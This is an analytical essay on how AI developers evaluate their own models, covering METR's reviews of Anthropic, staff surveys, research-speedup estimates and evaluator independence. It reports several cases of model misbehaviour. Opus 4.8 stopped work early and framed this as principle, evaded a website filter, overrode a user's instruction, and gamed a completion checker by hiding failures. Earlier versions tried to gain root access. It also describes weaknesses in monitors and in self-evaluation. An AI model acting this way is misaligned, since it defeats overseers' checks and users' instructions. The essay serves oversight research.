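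Such evidence adds more when it was more likely to reveal a flaw. In the example above, the weakened tests left a 6% chance of a flaw. If a separate outside test would detect the flaw half of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3%, which makes up for most of the damage from the weakened tests. If the outside test would detect the flaw only 10% of the time, a clean result hardly changes the chance. The outside tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour were probably closer to the 10% case because there was so little time for them.

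Outside reviewers may also depend on the developer's tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has reviewed several later Claude models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks. A bug in Anthropic's test software couldn't have affected those results, but the tasks weren't hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. When it reviewed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. Any error in Anthropic's scores could have carried over into that review.

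METR (2026) based its main conclusion about Mythos 5.2 on the model's good results in METR's own version of an AI research and development competition, and on information Anthropic supplied through a questionnaire and an interview. All three reviews mostly concern what the models can do, especially in AI research, so they can't replace tests of how the models behave.

### Evaluators from one family

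Claude models did much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6 with little human supervision, so favourable results may show only that Claude models are consistent with one another. The same objection applies to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training records and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. An automated audit of about 2,600 sessions used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7.

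Anthropic accepts that scores from Opus 4.7 could inherit that model's biases. It points to reassuring results from a label test like the one on Mythos Preview, but this kind of test can't detect shared errors. The outside testers of Opus 4.8 reduce the problem, but they covered fewer situations.

The objection is fair, though a related model can still find some faults. Opus 4.7's review found the speculation about graders, which Anthropic calls the most concerning trend in Opus 4.8's training. When Anthropic examined Opus 4.8's internal activity, it also found signs of similar, unwritten reasoning in a small but not negligible share of training episodes, which a summary of the model's written output could not have revealed. A second method with different weaknesses is therefore likely to add more than another Claude model reading the same text.

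### A model's review of the report

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also tried using a model to check the report itself. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the chapter on Opus 4.8's alignment, or whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion behind the chapter, and could direct other copies of itself to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented the state of its internal investigations or left out important concerns. It also asked for a short opinion that it could publish.

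Mythos Preview judged the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements. It also identified three weaknesses:

- Anthropic concluded that speculation about graders had not affected outward behaviour, but no evaluation specifically tested whether the model was gaming its training.
- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft could have connected users' reports of this more clearly with evidence from the model's internal activity.
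- Anthropic needed to confirm that one claim about late training applied to the version it was releasing.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of the first problem. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also included Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risks.

Such a review is useful because comparing a long chapter with months of messages is tedious, and few people outside the team would have the time or access to do it. The reviewer's criticisms were also specific enough for staff to act on. But Mythos Preview was comparing the report with what Anthropic's staff believed. If an unnoticed bug had distorted a test, the messages and the draft would contain the same wrong result, and the reviewer would find no discrepancy.

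The reviewer was also easily influenced. In an earlier attempt, it found a review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one, so Anthropic had to ask it to avoid such material. This is a reason to be cautious about a favourable verdict, since a model that reads hundreds of colleagues' messages may adopt their overall opinion in the same way. Anthropic could test the method by inserting a few false statements into a draft and counting how many the reviewer finds.

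### Safeguards for test software

The simplest of several remedies from ordinary software testing is to freeze the test software before anyone tests the final model. If a bug turns up later, the developer can fix it, record the change, and run the new model and its predecessor on both versions. Suppose the fix raises the predecessor's score from 50 to 52 and the new model's from 60 to 62. The gap between them is still 10 points. If the new model's score jumps to 68 instead, someone should find out why before release. There may be a good reason, such as a bug that affected only the longer programs that the new model writes. But this check can't detect a fault that inflates both models' scores equally.

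People outside the team can also review the work. For Opus 4.6, a separate group at Anthropic, called Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report on dangerous capabilities before senior management made its decision. But reviewers who read only a report will rarely find a bug in the software behind it. They could grade 20 or 30 outputs by hand before looking at the scores, which would reveal some wrong passes that nobody else had a reason to investigate. They should also read the code without a model's explanation beside it, at least at first, because programmers who start from an automatic review tend to search less in places the review didn't flag. Developers can also publish the code so that people outside the company can check it, as Anthropic did with the software it used to run Terminal-Bench.

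As a further check, a developer could have another developer's model write a second grading program from the same written instructions, without seeing the first, and then run both programs on the same saved outputs. If the programs disagree on 30 of 1,000 outputs, a person can read all 30. A developer that doesn't want to show a competitor its unreleased model's outputs could use an open model on its own computers. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both programs make, which may be common if the instructions are unclear.

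Engineers can plant faults to estimate how many problems the other checks miss. Suppose they insert 20 faults into a copy of the test software, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 6 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about eight real faults and two remain. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted faults, the reviewers' true hit rate could be from about 51% to 91%, which would leave between one and six real faults undiscovered.

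The same method would work for Opus 4.7's review of training records. If researchers added 200 records containing known bad behaviour and Opus 4.7 flagged 100 of them, they would learn that it misses about half, which would be hard to discover by reading records at random. But the planted records would have to resemble real ones. Records written by another Claude model might contain only the kinds of bad behaviour that Claude models easily recognise.

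## What a developer learns from using its own model

Engineers can only plant faults that resemble problems someone has already thought of. A developer can find other problems by using its own model. Before release, employees may give the model tasks that take hours or days, using code and documents that nobody prepared for a test, and they notice when the results cause trouble.

Internal use also produces far more responses than most tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 responses. A test with 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of showing the fault at least once. A company that generates a million responses in its daily work should have about 100 examples, though someone has to look for them.

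The model also has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 very consistently labelled records of real internal use as more realistic than records of tests, apart from one narrow group of tests. A model that can tell the two apart could behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it, so its behaviour in real use is a useful check on test results.

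### What people noticed in Opus 4.8

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Opus 4.8 extensively, and some outside customers tried them too. Both groups complained that the model was overconfident and tended to argue about facts. It often stopped early or asked unnecessary questions mid-task, and it had a strange habit of telling users to go to bed. It sometimes deleted files when the task only arguably required it. Users also reported mild flattery and an unpleasant tone when it refused a request.

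Pilot use can show that a model gives up halfway through a long job, which a test with one question and one answer can't. It can also show whether a fault disappears as training continues. Separately from its main list, Anthropic reports that users of earlier versions had complained of too much hedging and a colder manner.

Anthropic says that none of these complaints was entirely new, and that some did not match its measurements. Overconfidence may be one of these, since pilot users complained about it even though Opus 4.8 was overconfident about a tenth as often as its predecessor in one of Anthropic's tests. The test and the users can both be right, because the test concerned how thoroughly the model investigates a problem, while the users objected to how it behaved in arguments about facts. Such a mismatch is a good reason to read some of the conversations behind the complaint before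 trusting either.

Complaints don't show how common a fault is, since nobody counts the sessions in which it could have occurred. They also leave out mistakes that the user didn't notice. An engineer who asks a model for code they couldn't have written is in the same position as a rater who can't check an answer, and may report that everything went well.

### What the records showed

Anthropic automatically monitors most internal use of its models to find problems that nobody reports. This monitoring revealed several rare kinds of misbehaviour in Opus 4.8.

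In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Opus 4.8 tried to get around a filter that blocked certain websites, for example by disguising the destination of a request. It sometimes considered whether the filter was there to stop it. In one case it reasoned that "this is getting into evasion territory", then carried on because it was only seeking public data. In other cases, it retried a request after a website reported receiving too many, although the user had told it not to, because it reasoned that following the instruction would waste work.

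The most elaborate case involved an automatic check on whether the model had finished its task. Another model read the last 400 kilobytes of the record and, if it saw evidence of failing tests, told Opus 4.8 to continue. Opus 4.8 opened the program that ran the check and decided that some of the failures did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough passing results to push the old failures out of the part being checked. A task with a record shorter than 400 kilobytes would not have revealed this behavior.

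Earlier versions had gone further in a few cases. One tried to guess the password that gives full control of a computer. Another changed a setting so the test software would run the model's command with full permissions.

The monitored traffic included tests, and the attempts to get around the website filter happened during tests, so those attempts are not evidence about ordinary work. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-running deception, but those are the behaviours it would be most likely to miss.

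Anthropic considers the worst examples from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Claude Mythos Preview, but adds that staff had used Opus 4.8 less before release. Less use could make a model look safer than an equally bad one, because rare faults have fewer chances to appear. If both models committed a serious fault on average once in 100,000 completions, a million completions from one would almost certainly include it, while 50,000 from the other would have only a 39% chance of including it.

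According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20, 2026 it shut down the service that ran its training environments. A developer that runs its models on its own systems learns about such faults early, but it is also the first to be harmed by them.

### The survey of 16 staff

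Developers also use their employees' experience to judge how capable a model is. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company's safety policy requires a detailed argument that the risks of such a model are under control. Scores on short research tasks were no longer enough to answer the question, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of employees.

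Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and a better harness would, more likely than not, make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

Some of those five had given inconsistent answers. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

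Staff also said that the model missed simple solutions, had trouble adjusting its plans to new information, and lost track of large code bases. It sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day, but with a person guiding it. These comments are more informative than the vote because they identify abilities that Anthropic could test in the next model.

Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, who know the model best but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles, some of whom may have known less about what the model could do.

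### METR's objections

METR reviewed this argument in March and April 2026 and objected to the count, among other things. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's explanation that one of the five "was clearly answering something different". That person never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

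METR also objected to the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". With that option, 16 people who each estimated a 45% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who estimated a 1% chance. The difference matters a great deal because Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

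The wording may also have encouraged people to say no. Respondents first read that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing, the small sample and the follow-ups as minor issues.

The follow-ups deserve more attention than that, at least methodologically. Anthropic went back to the people whose answers implied that the model was very capable, but not to the 11 who had said it wasn't. If two of those 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. A one-sided check like this can lower but never raise the number of worrying answers. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but Anthropic could easily have contacted all 16.

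The question was what the model could do, and asking a hundred people with little basis for a forecast would not have settled it any more than asking 16 did. The small sample matters more for estimating staff opinion. If these were 16 random employees and none thought the model met the threshold, the share of all staff who did could still be as high as 17%.

METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of the research, it would not have completely replaced a researcher. But progress could still speed up dramatically, which is the danger the threshold is meant to warn of.

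METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely for reasons outside the survey. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have the evidence from those months of public use when it decided to release the model. METR would probably have disagreed about the risk if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report.

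### Why people misjudge their own speed

The same 16 employees estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. An earlier survey of heavy users had the same median and a mean above 200%, according to figures discussed in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Participants in the thread doubted the figures.

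METR had reason for similar doubts. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025), and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

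The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even the low end contradicts the programmers' belief that AI had saved them time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A programmer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. People know roughly how long they worked, but they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without AI. They may also overlook time spent waiting for a model and correcting its work, because waiting and correcting take less effort than writing code.

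Another problem is that people do different work when they have AI. An engineer might use a model to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. The engineer might naturally report saving almost five hours, even though they would never have made the chart without AI. The model did speed up the task, but the company gains only what the chart is worth.

The 2025 trial measured tools that are now very old, so its result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers today. METR got different results in its next trial, published in February 2026. Programmers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero.

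METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halved the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and didn't affect the rest, it would save 25% of the total time. If programmers withheld 30 of the tasks that AI would have halved, the saving on the remaining 70 would be only 14%. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and trials that rely on volunteers will underestimate its effect by more.

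The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were has not gone out of date. METR cites it as a reason to distrust Anthropic's survey, but employees who overestimate how much a model helps them may also overestimate how close it is to replacing a colleague, which would make their answer of "no" more convincing. METR's stronger point is that people can't easily judge what a model could do with better tools that nobody has built yet.

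### Counting what agents do

A developer can look at its logs instead of asking employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were using agents throughout the day, often several at once.

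By one measure, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this counts running time, not discoveries or better models. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the figure as one that finds an important bug. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but The Rundown AI notes that researchers had more computing power too, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

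Success rates are a better measure because they count only work that achieved something. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a second set of figures that OpenAI published in November. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
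| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The overall rate can therefore rise because researchers hand over more of the easy work, even if the agents have not improved. Researchers who grow more confident may also hand over harder tasks, which would make any improvement in the agents look smaller than it is. Grouping tasks by length reduces both problems but doesn't remove them, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

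The figures also depend on who judges success. OpenAI built the agents, used them, judged their success, and estimated how long a person would have needed. A researcher judging the work may accept it because it looks finished, and a model judging from the logs may share the agent's mistakes. The developer could have experts check a random sample of the tasks and use the results to correct the overall success rate, just as human ratings can correct an AI rater's average. It could also look at how much of the accepted code its engineers had to repair or replace a month later.

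OpenAI's success charts in September left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

In September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one intervention, so a developer that counts every success will report a much higher rate than one that counts only unaided successes. The overall rate is the right one for judging how useful the agents are, but the unaided rate is the right one for judging how close they are to replacing people.

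### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most consequential use of such evidence in 2026 was in a dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research is the cause, rather than something like faster growth in computing power.

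In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code it merged into its products. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version of the company's risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

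In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

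The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the score's rate of increase since October 2025 by its earlier rate. For example, if the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the detailed results, which the table lists alongside the August figures.

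| Estimate | What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, public | Research with AI and without it | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private report | One leading indicator | 1.97 |
| METR, November, main estimate | Progress since October 2025 and before | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | The same | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models included | The same | 1.4 |

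METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR thought the lower estimate of 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

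Anthropic and METR were partly measuring different things. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to the same research without it, which nobody can observe directly. METR compared two periods, which is easier to measure but includes other causes of faster progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If we simply take 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so a comparison with a period with no AI would give a higher figure.

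These estimates don't show whether the true value was just below two or just above it. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes both, and the choice of analysis alone can move the result from 1.1 to 2.9. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's central estimate but not of what the company knew. Because a safety rule depended on such an uncertain number, the range mattered more than the best guess, and "About two, and possibly more" would have made clear that the value might already have passed the threshold.

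Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

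Some evidence of rapid progress doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software tasks that public models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. This finding can't show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### From faster people to faster progress

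The median employee in February's survey reported working twice as fast, but that would not by itself make Anthropic's models improve twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and an idea that takes a day instead of a week to write up as code may still need a month of training to test. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress:

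1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to do so by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3, to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Suppose that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better methods, so that output is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
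3. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for the calculation. The match is weak support because the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour accounted for 30% of research output instead of half, the second step would require 10 to 39 times the labour instead of 4 to 9. The figure of 12 is also a self-report, and METR's programmers misjudged their own speed-up. The calculation is more useful as a warning that even a correctly measured speed-up for individuals differs from the speed-up of a whole company.

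### What each measure can establish

No single measure covers everything a developer wants to know about its own use.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from pilot users | That a fault exists | How common it is |
| Staff surveys | Where people think the model helps or falls short | How much faster they really work |
| Usage logs | How much people use the model, and for what | Whether the work was worth doing |
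| Task success rates | How many assigned tasks agents finish, by the judge's standard | Whether research as a whole is faster |
| Controlled trials | How much AI changes the time or quality of the tasks in the trial | The effect on tasks that people withhold, or on the whole company |
| Trends in benchmark scores | Whether models are improving faster than before | Why |

Controlled trials are the only measure in the table that directly compares work with AI to work without it. A developer is well placed to run one because it already has the staff, tasks and models. It could choose tasks at random from its normal queue, so that nobody can hold back the ones where AI would help most, then randomly assign some to be done without AI. Suppose task times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in their natural logarithm. About 370 tasks, half of them done without AI, would then be enough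 to estimate a speed-up of 2.0 with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.4.

If AI makes people several times as fast, a study in which staff do half their tasks without it would make those tasks take several times as long. Some work may no longer be possible without AI. A less disruptive design would give some staff the newest model and others its predecessor. This would measure only what the new model adds, but that is often what a developer has to judge before a release.

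## Conflicts of interest and outside checks

A developer that evaluates its own model chooses the tests, decides when to stop testing and writes up the result. Because it both builds and uses the model, it has three reasons to want a favorable result. It wants to sell the model, keep any lead it gains by using the model before release, and avoid restrictions that would slow its own staff. Even if no one lies, each of these motives could influence decisions on which honest people might disagree.

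### What each interest could distort

A developer's interest in sales could affect which tests it runs and reports. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is winning the commercial race and talks of a market worth $30 trillion. Suppose a developer has five equally good versions of a test, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If it reports only the highest score, that score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, even though it was not made up.

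There is little evidence that developers have done this with recent models. Despite its expert testers' doubts, OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but nobody has shown that revenue drove the choice. Anthropic put the lower of two scores for Opus 4.6 in its main table and gave a competitor's model the higher of its two, the opposite of what one would expect from a sales motive. A machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI, while preparing for a share sale, dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks. OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups, so the reorganisation doesn't show that the company stopped running any particular test.

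The lead a developer gains from using its own model internally could affect when it stops testing and lets its staff use the model. Suppose a new model would raise the pace of a company's research from 1.7 to 1.9 times its old rate. If the company held the model back for another 60 days of tests, it would lose 12 days' worth of progress at the old rate. Customers wouldn't notice the delay, but a company with a rival two weeks behind might consider that a large loss.

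The evidence that developers rush evaluations so they can use their own models sooner is circumstantial. Outside testers had only days with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's engineers used the model to debug its own tests under time pressure, but a hurry to sell the model could also explain both facts. However, Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which presumably reduced any lead they had.

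Crossing a threshold in a safety policy can oblige a developer to produce new safety arguments or add safeguards, so it has a reason to word a borderline result as falling below the threshold. The evidence is strongest for this conflict of interest. Two of Anthropic's choices made the situation look less worrying. It counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research while expressing less certainty in its private report.

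The two mistakes still don't establish a motive. Anthropic itself gave METR the private report that exposed the difference in wording. A pattern across many errors would be more informative, because honest mistakes should make a model look safer about as often as they make it look riskier. If a developer made ten independent honest mistakes, the probability that all ten would make its model look safer is about 1 in 1,000. Two mistakes are far too few for this test. Reviewers also mostly look for understated risks, so they will find more of them even if a developer overstates risks just as often. They could correct for this by recording overstated risks too.

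### Why developers test themselves

Even critics of self-evaluation should want the developer to do much of the evaluation, because its staff can examine unreleased versions, training data and internal records that outsiders rarely see. They can also repeat a test the same afternoon and discuss the results without first removing trade secrets.

Knowing a model well also helps in evaluating it. In an early post on evaluating AI systems, Anthropic described a test of social bias on which its models seemed to do extremely well. Anthropic's own staff looked more closely and found that the results were "technically unbiased" but useless, because the models weren't really answering the questions. The same post reported difficulties with test suites built by outsiders, including BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from many contributors. A suite that uses the same prompt format for every model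 can underrate a model that works best with a different one.

These are good reasons for insiders to run tests, but weaker reasons for letting them make the final judgment. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern about AI may be sincere but still objects to the industry policing itself. Cotra adds that outside scientists have different incentives, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone but they gain much less than company employees from going faster. They would probably balance safety and speed differently from employees even if the two groups agreed on every fact.

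Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, has called for independent evaluators with real authority. An evaluator without authority depends on the cooperation of the developer, which can refuse a request for data, ignore the conclusion or end the arrangement.

Another proposal, from *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, is for developers to submit their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them, keep them private and publish the results. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. The proposal would work best for abilities that a test can score clearly. Crash tests also follow an agreed standard, whereas Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

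### How METR's terms changed

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much depends on the contract between an evaluator and a developer. In 2026, the terms moved from a veto over the whole review towards a right to remove particular information.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, spring | The risk report and some non-public material | General veto |
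| Misalignment, published October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| Pace of research, published November 5 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced October 15 | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; redaction within set categories |

The dates overlap because METR had agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

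A veto can distort the public record even if the evaluator doesn't soften its reviews. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 70 of them favourable, and developers block half of the other 30. Readers then see 85 reviews, 82% of them favourable, and may not know that 15 are missing. There is no sign that Anthropic used its veto this way. It allowed METR to publish the spring review, in which METR said that the company's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion.

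Under the terms for the November reports, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is an improvement, because readers at least know that something is missing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

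Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument has substance, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk under review. But it also suits Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't see the redacted material to judge which consideration mattered more.

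The redactions matter more because, as METR reports, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Before the November reports, Cotra argued that readers should have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. A second evaluator could partly address this problem by reviewing the same confidential evidence and publishing its own conclusion. That would test METR's judgment without giving the details to competitors.

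### Employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the embedded team on October 15. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators, who publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and mentioned early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

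The case for evaluators working inside the company is strongest for risks from internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the most serious risks. By then, staff may have used the model for a long time, and it could have interfered with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on company procedures that an outsider who receives only the finished model can't inspect, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model.

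Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. Questioning a finished model would not have revealed them. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describes a team of six whose findings Anthropic cannot veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and that it decides what belongs in them. Set categories restrict the company more than a right to redact anything non-public would, but a broad reading of "commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot. An independent arbitrator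 for disputed cases would make the limit more credible.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Anthropic also says in its announcement that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

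METR's operational independence is more doubtful, because it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The cancellation left an important question without an outside answer, though it didn't suppress a known result, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

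Personal ties are a further problem. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail to meet the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

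Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, but Gyges is right that METR lacks an examiner's authority. Examiners have legal power to inspect a bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic's invitation. Still, it goes too far to conclude that METR isn't a meaningful check at all. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's survey count and questioned whether the company's models were still below the warning threshold, which a reviewer that merely protected Anthropic would have been unlikely to do.

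Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways embedded evaluations can fail: the evaluators may have too little access, too few resources, or too little influence on the company's decisions. METR's access has clearly improved. Its influence on decisions is much harder to observe. A team of six is also small for a company whose models produce more records than its own staff can read.

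### OpenAI's version

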